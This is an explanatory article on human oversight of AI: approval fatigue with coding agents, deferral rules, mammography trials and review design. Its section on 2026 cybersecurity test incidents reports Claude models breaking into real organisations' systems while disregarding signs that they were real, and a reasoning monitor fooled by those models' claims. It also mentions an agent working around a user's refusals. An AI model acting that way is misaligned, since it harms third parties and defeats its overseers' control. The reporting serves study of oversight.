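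A one-day experiment would measure a gain of 6 points, twice the lasting benefit. A longer trial can also overstate the benefit if it provides the tool for a random half of each radiologist's cases. Suppose that using the tool half the time changes radiologists as much as using it all the time. After a year, the trial would find 83% with the tool and 75% without it, a gain of 8 points, because the tool has made the radiologists worse at the cases they read without it.

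The bail trial in Dane County randomised cases in this way. An earlier analysis found no sign that seeing the score in one case affected the judge's later decisions, although Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

They propose randomising people instead of cases. Some people always have the tool, some never do, some start at staggered dates and others stop at staggered dates. The people who never have the tool are the comparison group for both effects: comparing them with people who have just started gives the immediate effect, and with people who have just stopped, the skilling effect. The two colonoscopy studies had no doctors who went without AI throughout, so neither could separate the effect of AI from the effect of time.

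Such a trial needs many participants because they are divided into groups. It also depends on the tool staying the same throughout and giving one recommendation at a time, which suits a tool that reads scans better than an AI agent.

### What changes with AI agents

A radiologist checks one AI output per scan. A programmer who asks an AI agent to fix a bug in an online shop may have to supervise hundreds of actions, as the agent reads files, runs commands, changes code and tests the result. Checking the finished code isn't enough, because the agent might have deleted a file or sent out customer data while working on it.

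*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that "oversight degrades the overseer," meaning that current ways of building and using agents undermine the human oversight they depend on. The paper is by Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face and Samir Passi of the research institute Data & Society.

Part of their argument is that an agent produces reasoning, plans, commands and messages to other programs faster than anyone can read them, and that its summary of what it did may be wrong. The programmer also has two jobs, getting the shop fixed and making sure the agent does no harm, and every minute spent on the second delays the first. People cope by taking shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

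Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approval could make later agents harder to supervise. Companies train and evaluate agents partly on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever comes with a short, confident summary, training may favour agents that write such summaries, and users will then examine them even less. This is plausible, but they present it as a possibility and have not shown that it happens.

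They also expect long-term AI use to erode the expertise that overseers need. The evidence for this is weaker than their slogan suggests. They rely partly on developers' own accounts and an early study of brain activity during essay writing, and the colonoscopy results conflict. Their claim about attention has better support, because companies and researchers have begun to measure what people do when an agent asks for permission.

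### How often people approve and interrupt agents

Coding agents commonly ask the user before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval. Plans come up less often than single commands, are easier to understand, and give people more to disagree with.

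Anthropic then tested whether people would notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly harmful command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). About 17% of testers refused the command when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

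Fatigue explains only part of this poor result. Even early in a session, the testers missed about five in six of the dangerous commands, so frequent breaks would at best have kept them at that level. They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and a developer with a real customer database might be more careful. If the people who click through quickly are also the ones who reach 50 requests, some of the decline comes from differences between testers rather than from individual testers getting worse.

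Requiring human approval as well as the automated check would have stopped 943 dangerous commands instead of 937, because people refused only 6 that the check would have allowed. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, since auto mode lets its agents work for longer without stopping. It still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when those actions would change important live systems.

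People did much better in another randomised experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who had to approve each action stopped about 60% of the requests that went beyond what the agent should have done, approving 96 of 238 (40.3%). Each person saw seven such requests, so mistakes were common enough to keep them alert, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a whole session. Real work is probably closer to Anthropic's experiment in how often such requests appear.

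Alternatives to case-by-case approval are not necessarily safer. In an early sample of 94 people from the same experiment, participants who wrote rules in advance for what the agent could do blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action.

Outside experiments, researchers have to infer attention from records of people's work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined how people review code written by agents and found that they approved more of it over time while writing 28% fewer comments. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. The study can't fully rule out that the reviewers had learned the agents were reliable. It argues that reviewers who had only come to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before, but this isn't quite convincing, because it makes sense to spend less time checking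 something that is seldom wrong. To find out whether the reviewers had cut back too far, researchers would have to plant errors in the code and measure how many were caught.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) told researchers that they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. Refusing requests could also be frustrating. After one practitioner turned down several, the agent tried another approach, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit they had tried to set.

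Many people turn off approval requests. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of a Claude Code study that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months, although the typical run lasted 45 seconds.

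Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. They seem to have moved from approving each step (being "in the loop") to watching and stepping in (being "on the loop"). The Decoder attributes the longer runs to growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product. The interruptions are harder to interpret, because someone who has turned off approvals has no other way to correct the agent while it works, and the figures don't show whether users stepped in at the right moments.

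*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned approvals off, so the agent could act without asking. In 31, the approval request gave too little information for a sensible decision. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions and the user sees only its name, so paying more attention would not help.

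### Amazon's move away from case-by-case approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, has argued that companies shouldn't treat a human in the loop as the gold standard. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing...*, he bases this on "normalization of deviance", in which people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes normal. For example, a nurse who runs to every alarm on the first day responds more slowly after weeks of false ones and may eventually miss a real emergency. Brandwine expects the work of people who approve an agent's actions to decline similarly, from good to adequate and soon to poor.

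Amazon's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, and the logs record whom it acted for. Automatic rules forbid destructive actions and limit the agent's permissions to what its task needs. The person who deployed the agent is responsible for the results, even if they did not approve the individual steps.

Brandwine gave an argument without data, but Anthropic's experiment points to the same conclusion. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, observes that Amazon also has a commercial reason to want fewer human checkpoints, because it sells services for running large numbers of agents. This incentive is a reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

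Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon added reviews by senior engineers after a series of incidents that internal documents linked to changes made with AI. Amazon said that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer followed bad advice an agent had drawn from an outdated internal page. The added reviews are compatible with Brandwine's position, because a senior engineer who examines a complete change before it goes live makes fewer and better-informed decisions than someone who approves each command.

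The weakness of Amazon's approach is that it holds the person who deployed the agent responsible. That employee could become Elish's crumple zone, blamed for something the agent did overnight under permissions someone else designed. Case-by-case approval has the same problem, and The Next Web quotes IBM calling it "liability laundering". Under any arrangement, it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could have foreseen or prevented.

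### What Mitchell and colleagues propose

Mitchell and colleagues want companies that build agents to take the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. Agents should ask for approval less often and at better moments. They could work freely within set limits, leave routine checks to software, and submit all the changes in a finished piece of work for review together. Before an action with serious consequences, the agent should stop and offer alternatives, or ask the user what assumption their approval depends on. Users could also record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, which prevents them from anchoring on it.

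Mitchell and colleagues propose that organisations using agents introduce compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks, shifts for long-running work, and regular periods in which people do the job without AI, much as Bainbridge proposed for plant operators. Overseers should know the work well, should not benefit from approving it, and should not have output targets that penalise them for taking time.

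They also want organisations to measure whether oversight is working. It may be weakening if people spend less time on each review while their approval rate stays the same, or if they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them gives more direct evidence, and an organisation could give reviewers who miss them a break or retraining. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators awake, because they would stop trusting it. An organisation can reduce that risk by telling people afterwards which errors were planted.

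Such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and a manager could use the results to rank employees. Employees would then have a reason to improve their figures, for instance by leaving each request open for a minute before approving it.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results, because a search engine returns pages for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. They agree that clearer explanations and better records would help, but say these won't be enough because a tired person won't read them.

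Their proposals draw on decades of automation research, but they have not tested the proposals together on people supervising agents. The evidence on approvals best supports reducing the number of requests and making each one easier to understand. Breaks and rotation address fatigue, which accounted for only a small part of the failures in Anthropic's experiment. They also take staff time, so an organisation should probably change the requests first.

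### The cybersecurity test incidents of 2026

Human error and poor judgement by AI models both contributed to four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. In each, a Claude model broke into other organisations' real computer systems during a cybersecurity test. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had made a setup error that left the tests connected to the internet.

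When Anthropic first disclosed three of the incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures. In their written reasoning, the models had regularly referred to the internet as simulated, and Anthropic took this as evidence that they believed it was. Anthropic has since revised its explanation to say that the models had considerable evidence that the systems were real, tended to disregard or misinterpret it, and were willing to risk harm to complete their task.

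Anthropic's researchers checked this by rerunning the models from points in the original records with some of the evidence changed. In the most serious case, clearer signs that the setting was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had correctly identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. That model became much less likely to continue when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

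Both causes were necessary. If the tests had been properly cut off from the internet, the models could not have reached anyone else's systems, however badly they reasoned. If the models had taken the signs seriously, they would have stopped once they were online. Cutting off the connection is more dependable because it doesn't rely on a model's judgement. But people will sometimes set up a test wrongly, and the damage then depends on how the model behaves.

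Nobody stopped the models in time. The runs involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, and Anthropic found the first three incidents only later, when it used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 records. That search missed some relevant records, so the fourth incident, from January, wasn't discovered until August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, and the first stage flagged 9.2 million for closer review. A person spending one minute on each flagged record would need about 77 years of full-time work, so Anthropic had Claude read them.

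Supervision by a model has its own risks. Anthropic tested a newer monitor that reads models' reasoning afterwards and found that it would have missed the most serious incident, because it accepted the monitored model's repeated statements that the setting was simulated. But Anthropic's monitors that block actions while a model is working reliably caught the same kinds of behaviour.

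## Dividing cases between people and AI

An organisation with too many AI outputs to check can use deferral, which means sending some cases to a person and letting the system decide the rest. A good deferral rule sends the person the cases they are more likely than the system to get right, provided the improvement is worth their time.

### Setting a threshold

The rule starts with an estimate of q, the probability that the AI's answer to a case is right. A model's raw confidence score is a poor estimate because many models are overconfident. Developers can correct this by grouping old cases by score and counting how many answers in each group were right. If only 80% of answers with a score of 0.95 were right, q for those cases is 80%.

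The rule also needs h, the person's accuracy on similar cases, and k, the cost of the person's time. If an error costs L, leaving the case to the AI has an expected cost of (1 − q)L, and passing it to the person has an expected cost of (1 − h)L + k. Passing it on is cheaper when

q < h − k/L.

The right-hand side is the threshold. If the person's time is free, the rule assigns the case to the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate. As review becomes more expensive relative to an error, the threshold falls and fewer cases go to the person.

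In the earlier invented example, the hospital's tool read 900 of 1,000 scans correctly, and the radiologist alone read 800 correctly. Suppose those scans fall into three groups according to the tool's confidence.

| Tool's confidence (q) | Scans | Tool right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 600 | 588 | 492 (82%) |
| 90% | 200 | 180 | 158 (79%) |
| 66% | 200 | 132 | 150 (75%) |

The radiologist beats the tool only on the scans with 66% confidence. If the radiologist reads those 200 and the tool classifies the other 800, they get 588 + 180 + 150 = 918 right. That is more than either gets right alone, and the radiologist reads only a fifth of the scans.

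Suppose each reading costs $10 and each error costs $1,000. The threshold for the least certain scans is then 75% − 1% = 74%, so they go to the radiologist. If an error costs only $100, the threshold drops to 65%, and it is cheaper to accept the tool's mistakes than to pay for the readings.

### How the rule goes wrong

If the tool's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the 200 scans it passed to the radiologist would be no harder than the rest. The radiologist would read 160 of them correctly, compared with 180 for the tool, so the total number of correct readings would fall to 880. Weak confidence signals were also one reason why Shi and colleagues' rules for choosing between people and AI gained almost nothing.

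Overloading the radiologist does similar damage. If the radiologist has to rush and gets only 60% of the difficult scans right, the total falls to 888, which is worse than using the tool alone. The hospital would then do better to pass on fewer scans or hire another reviewer. It should also measure the radiologist's accuracy on the difficult scans. Using the overall accuracy of 80% would set the threshold too high, because scans that are hard for the tool are often hard for people too.

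In *learned deferral*, developers train a model to predict which cases a person will handle better than it will. They use past cases for which they have both the correct answer and an expert's answer. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added information about how uncertain the model was and tested the method on chest X-rays that might show fluid around the lungs. Their method and an ordinary learned rule both reached an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 penalises missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1). To reach that score, their method passed 36% of patients to an expert, compared with 69% for the ordinary rule.

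Such a rule depends on the experts whose answers it learned from. A hospital that replaces its staff may have to collect new answers and train the rule again.

### The MASAI breast screening trial

The largest trial of dividing cases this way used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support.

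In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

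| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether AI support was *non-inferior*, meaning not worse by more than a set margin. The researchers allowed an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI support was within the margin. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

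The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), and it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, so the sensitivity figures imply that screening found about 340 and 260 cancers respectively. Screening therefore found about 80 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers might have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm, but two years of follow-up is too short to tell.

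Lund University also reports that AI support cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Because one radiologist still read every scan, the cut could hardly have exceeded 50%. However, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a study of Norwegian breast centres, found that halving the reading would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' overall workload. Reading a screening mammogram takes 30 to 60 seconds, and radiologists there also examine women with symptoms.

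How much work the software saves also depends on how a clinic uses it. Roy, Sossavi and Molière warn in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* that replacing the second radiologist with AI on every scan may just create more disagreements for other radiologists to settle. Their review finds that sorting scans by risk consistently halves the workload without reducing detection.

MASAI introduced the risk scores and the marks together, so it can't show which of them helped radiologists find more cancers. A radiologist also read every scan, so the trial didn't test what would happen if nobody read the low-scoring ones.

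Other evidence suggests that MASAI's cut-off would be too high for that. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the software version used in MASAI with a newer one. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening found. A clinic that let it clear every scan with a score of 9 or less would have missed about one in eight of those cancers. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5%, so a routine software update can change which scans get a second reader.

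### Radiologists who gained nothing from AI advice

Giving radiologists AI advice doesn't always help them. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays. The radiologists read some X-rays with the AI's estimated probabilities of disease and some without. The researchers also varied whether the radiologists could see the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had. They judged the readings against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

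The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy didn't improve and they took 4% longer. The clinical history did make them more accurate, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

The average combined two opposite effects. The advice helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and did harm when the AI was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes by the radiologists, who gave the AI's estimates too little weight and treated them as independent evidence even though the AI was looking at the same X-ray.

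Too little weight alone would only have reduced the benefit of the advice, but double-counting evidence can make a judgement worse. Suppose a disease has a 50% probability, and a radiologist notices a faint shadow that raises it to 70%. The AI responds to the same shadow and also estimates 70%. The radiologist should stay at 70%, because the AI's estimate adds no new evidence. Treating the two opinions as independent would wrongly raise the probability to about 84%.

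The researchers then used their data to calculate who should read each X-ray, given the AI's estimate. For one common finding, cloudy areas in the lungs, it was best to leave most cases to either the AI alone or the radiologist alone, and to give very few to a radiologist with AI advice. The best division depended on the cost of a missed diagnosis. If a miss cost less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it cost enough, radiologists should handle 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. The most accurate division also saved $4.90 of the $10 per patient that it cost to have radiologists read everything.

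This was a calculation, and no clinic tried the division on new patients. Radiologists who knew that all their cases were difficult for the AI might read them differently. The calculation also depends on the mistakes radiologists make now. If they learned to combine the AI's estimates correctly with their own, it would be worth having radiologists and the AI read many more cases together.

MASAI's radiologists did see AI marks and found more cancers. A mark shows where to look, which may make it easier to use than a probability, but the task or the software could also explain the difference.

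### Testing a division of work on new people

A division of work between people and AI that looks good on old data needs to be tested on new people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports such a test for fact-checking. In the first stage, 1,501 American adults judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, after being shown GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as GPT-4o's 73.3%.

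However, the people and the model did well on different statements. When the model put the probability that a statement was true at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When the model was confident, people would have been right more often if they had followed it. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the model rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%.

The researchers used these results to set thresholds. The model would judge any statement it rated less than 33% or more than 69% likely to be true, and people would judge the rest. The researchers predicted 75.1% accuracy if people could see the model's estimates and 74.8%, with slightly different thresholds, if they couldn't. People judging every statement without help would be 67.3% accurate.

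In the second stage, new participants tried five arrangements, including these three, and all five results came within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. Dividing the statements between people and the model worked, but showing people the model's estimates for the uncertain statements made no detectable difference. For an organisation that can automate, this is good evidence that AI advice adds little once the AI handles the high-confidence cases.

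The researchers also estimated the effect of using a better model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web and was right on 86.4% of the statements. The share of statements best left to people would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the gain from dividing the statements, rather than letting the model decide them all, would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. These estimates assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's.

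*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for people who double-count evidence they share with an AI. Once the AI is accurate enough, it does better alone than a person does with its advice. If the two have very similar information, the AI only has to be more accurate than the person. If the person knows more that the AI doesn't, the AI has to be more accurate by some margin.

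### How much review an agent needs

Companies that use AI agents have to decide how much of the work to send to reviewers. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a way to measure this. The company runs the agent on cases with known answers and records the agent's reported confidence in each one. On half the cases, it looks for the confidence threshold that meets its accuracy target with the least review. Cases below the threshold go to reviewers. The company then tests the same threshold on the other half. The agent qualifies only if even a cautious estimate of the overall accuracy meets the target.

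Let c be the share of cases the agent settles itself, a its accuracy on those cases, and h the share of the remaining cases that reviewers get right. Then

overall accuracy = ca + (1 − c)h.

The researchers tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the cases used to set the thresholds, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to reviewers and Sonnet only 29.6%. Sonnet's confidence was a better guide to its accuracy, and it was right on about 84% of the cases it kept, compared with about 78% for GPT-5.4.

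The exact gap between the two is less reliable than it looks, because models tend to give confidence as a few round numbers and small changes in the target can sharply increase how many cases people must review. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and the only workable threshold for it sent every case to a person.

A bigger weakness is that no reviewers took part. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the cases right, which may be optimistic because they receive the cases the agent was least sure about. By their method, Sonnet would still meet the target if reviewers were right on 68% of their cases, but GPT-5.4 would need about 81%. A company should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy before it relies on the threshold.

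### AI alone on routine cases

A Spanish breast-screening trial tested letting AI clear low-risk scans without a radiologist, which MASAI did not do. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) covers 31,301 women whose scans went through two processes in parallel. In one, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, AI cleared the low-risk scans, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The first process protected the women from cancers that the AI might have missed.

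The process with AI needed 63.6% less reading and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. It also called back 5.5% of women for further tests instead of 4.8%, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, or about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer found. The increase in recalls was too large to meet the trial's non-inferiority standard.

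The risk of missing cancers depends on how many scans the AI clears. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* describes an older simulation in which radiologists skipped the scans with the lowest scores. Skipping the lowest 60% missed none of the cancers that screening had found, skipping 70% missed 0.3%, and skipping 80% missed 2.6%.

One argument for letting AI read such scans alone is that people add little. Radiologists in screening programmes read hundreds of images a week, most of them normal, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that programmes are short of radiologists. Radiologists could spend the time saved on normal scans on women who need further tests. Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025) reports that Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers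 behind the chest X-ray experiment, want clearly separate roles for radiologists and AI. They think trying to blend the two has left radiologists caught between distrusting the software and depending on it.

The strongest objection is that errors on routine cases become hard to detect. Suppose the AI clears 20,000 scans and misses ten cancers. A radiologist who checked a random 1,000 of those scans would probably find no missed cancers. The programme would have to wait for the cancers to cause symptoms or show up at the next screening, and by then a software update or a new scanner might have changed the AI's performance. Radiologists who see only difficult scans might also lose some of their skill.

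The law is also unsettled. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* interprets the EU's AI Act as requiring people to oversee AI decisions in health care, but suggests the definition of oversight might eventually let AI read low-risk mammograms alone.

Mistakes in fact-checking are usually easy to correct, so there is already a good case for accepting AI's confident answers without human review. Breast screening programmes have more reason to wait for interval cancer figures from trials in which AI clears scans alone. Until then, they can follow MASAI's rule and have a radiologist read every scan. Judging by the savings in the two trials, this would require about 39,000 more readings per 100,000 women than letting AI clear scans alone. At 30 to 60 seconds each, those readings would take roughly 330 to 650 hours, or two to four months of one radiologist's working time.

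## Designing the review of AI output

Where people still check AI output, someone has to design the check. A hospital can show a radiologist the AI tool's marks with the scan, or withhold them until the radiologist has recorded a reading. It can also add an explanation of the marks, a confidence figure or a warning light. A design is good if the benefit of the additional AI errors it helps reviewers catch outweighs the harm from any additional correct outputs it leads them to override.

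### Answering before seeing the AI

The usual remedy for anchoring is *cognitive forcing*, a design that makes people think before they accept advice. In its simplest form, the reviewer records an answer, sees the AI's, and may then revise their own. Other versions make the reviewer wait for the advice or ask for it.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reported encouraging results for all three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion. In the study, 199 online participants saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button. The table shows the share who picked the right ingredient to remove.

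| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing raised the catch rate from 8% to 27%, but people who had never seen the AI's advice still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The figures imply that accuracy on questions the AI got right fell from about 72% when people saw the advice at once to 67% with forcing, so rejecting good advice cancelled most of the gain. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) makes the same point about this experiment.

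Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. The designs did worst with participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking, presumably the people a hospital would most want to slow down.

Asking reviewers a specific question may work better than a general demand to think. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI wrote a plan and a draft. Asking participants what the plan assumed reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental effort. Asking what would happen if a step changed worked less well, although participants thought it more helpful. Asking both questions may have been worse than asking only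 one.

### The heart-sound experiment

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues gave doctors a harder test in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, November 2026). They asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls the participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. All of them read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

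The AI's accuracy then fell from 90% on the first ten sounds to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and zero on the last ten. In the last block, the picture of each sound also came from a different recording, a further clue that something had broken. Half the participants saw the advice before they listened, while the other half classified each sound first and could then revise their answer.

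Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The sounds had not become harder, since the unaided answers of the group that went first did not get significantly less accurate. In the last three blocks, participants did better than the AI but worse than those unaided answers, so they would have done better without the advice.

All the advice in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so accuracy in that block equals the share of errors caught. Participants who saw the advice first caught 65% of the errors, and those who had answered first caught 52%. The difference between the groups changed significantly over the four blocks, but the gap in the last block could be due to chance (p is about 0.09, estimated from the reported averages and spreads). It is safer to conclude that requiring people to answer first didn't help than that it did harm.

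Few participants noticed that the AI had become less reliable. Only six of the 48 mentioned it afterwards, and only 18 said so when asked directly, although the AI had been wrong on half of all the sounds.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI. In the group that answered first, confidence in those answers fell from block to block while accuracy held steady. Requiring a first answer gives reviewers an independent judgment, but they still have to keep that answer when the AI disagrees, and these participants had been told that the AI was almost always right. As the paper describes the procedure, they also received no feedback that might have corrected this impression.

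The experiment was unrealistic because a real tool would seldom fail so quickly or completely, but that offers little reassurance, since a slower decline should be harder to notice. The task was also narrow, because a doctor with the patient in the room would have had other evidence to weigh against the advice.

### Who goes first in a diagnosis

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether clinicians scored differently when they saw an AI's analysis before or after giving their own, using an AI that was good at the task. Seventy American clinicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with theirs, list disagreements and discuss them. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%. The difference was not significant,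 but the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about ten points.

Seeing the AI first was better by 8.9 points on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient. One would expect this because the AI, which scored 87% alone, performed better than the clinicians. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, so the trial gives little evidence of how clinicians would cope with bad advice.

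Both groups did better than the 75% that clinicians scored with conventional resources. That baseline came from the first answers of the clinicians who later saw the AI's opinion, so part of their gain may come from taking a second look at the case. Their scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after the second look.

The AI's analysis was also influenced by the clinicians' diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, its supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. A second opinion adds little when it repeats the first, but software could prevent this repetition by withholding the clinician's answer until the model has finished its own analysis.

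Having people answer first still has two benefits. They keep practising, which Schlicker and colleagues think may protect their skill, and the hospital gets a baseline for how accurate each reviewer is without help.

### Explanations and displayed confidence

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested whether reviewers who can see why an AI gave an answer can tell good reasons from bad ones. The study had about 100 online participants in each condition and used three tasks, which were judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering questions from a law school admission test.

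On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%, better than either alone, which is called complementarity. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer did not improve on this (88%). On both the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people less accurate when that answer was wrong. Explanations written by a person did no better overall, so the poor quality of the explanations was not the whole problem.

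The same experiment can't show that displaying the AI's confidence helped, although it is often cited as a reason to do so. Every group that had the AI's answer also saw its confidence. Buçinca and colleagues compared explanations with and without a confidence figure and found no significant difference. Bansal and colleagues' participants also learned after each answer whether they had been right, and earned money for each correct one. On the reviews, they got an extra bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't do by copying the AI. The feedback or the pay might explain why they used the AI's advice so well.

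The AI's confidence scores also have to be accurate. For the beer and book reviews, the researchers had to correct the raw confidence scores before showing them to anyone.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* suggests that the results are disappointing because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. *AI Watchdog* reports that in five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem. An arrow pointing at a bleed on a scan meets that condition, but a paragraph on why a patient's kidneys may fail next week probably doesn't, because a doctor would have to check it against the chart.

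The format of the AI's output also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans and a short description. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

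| Format | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed the AI's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

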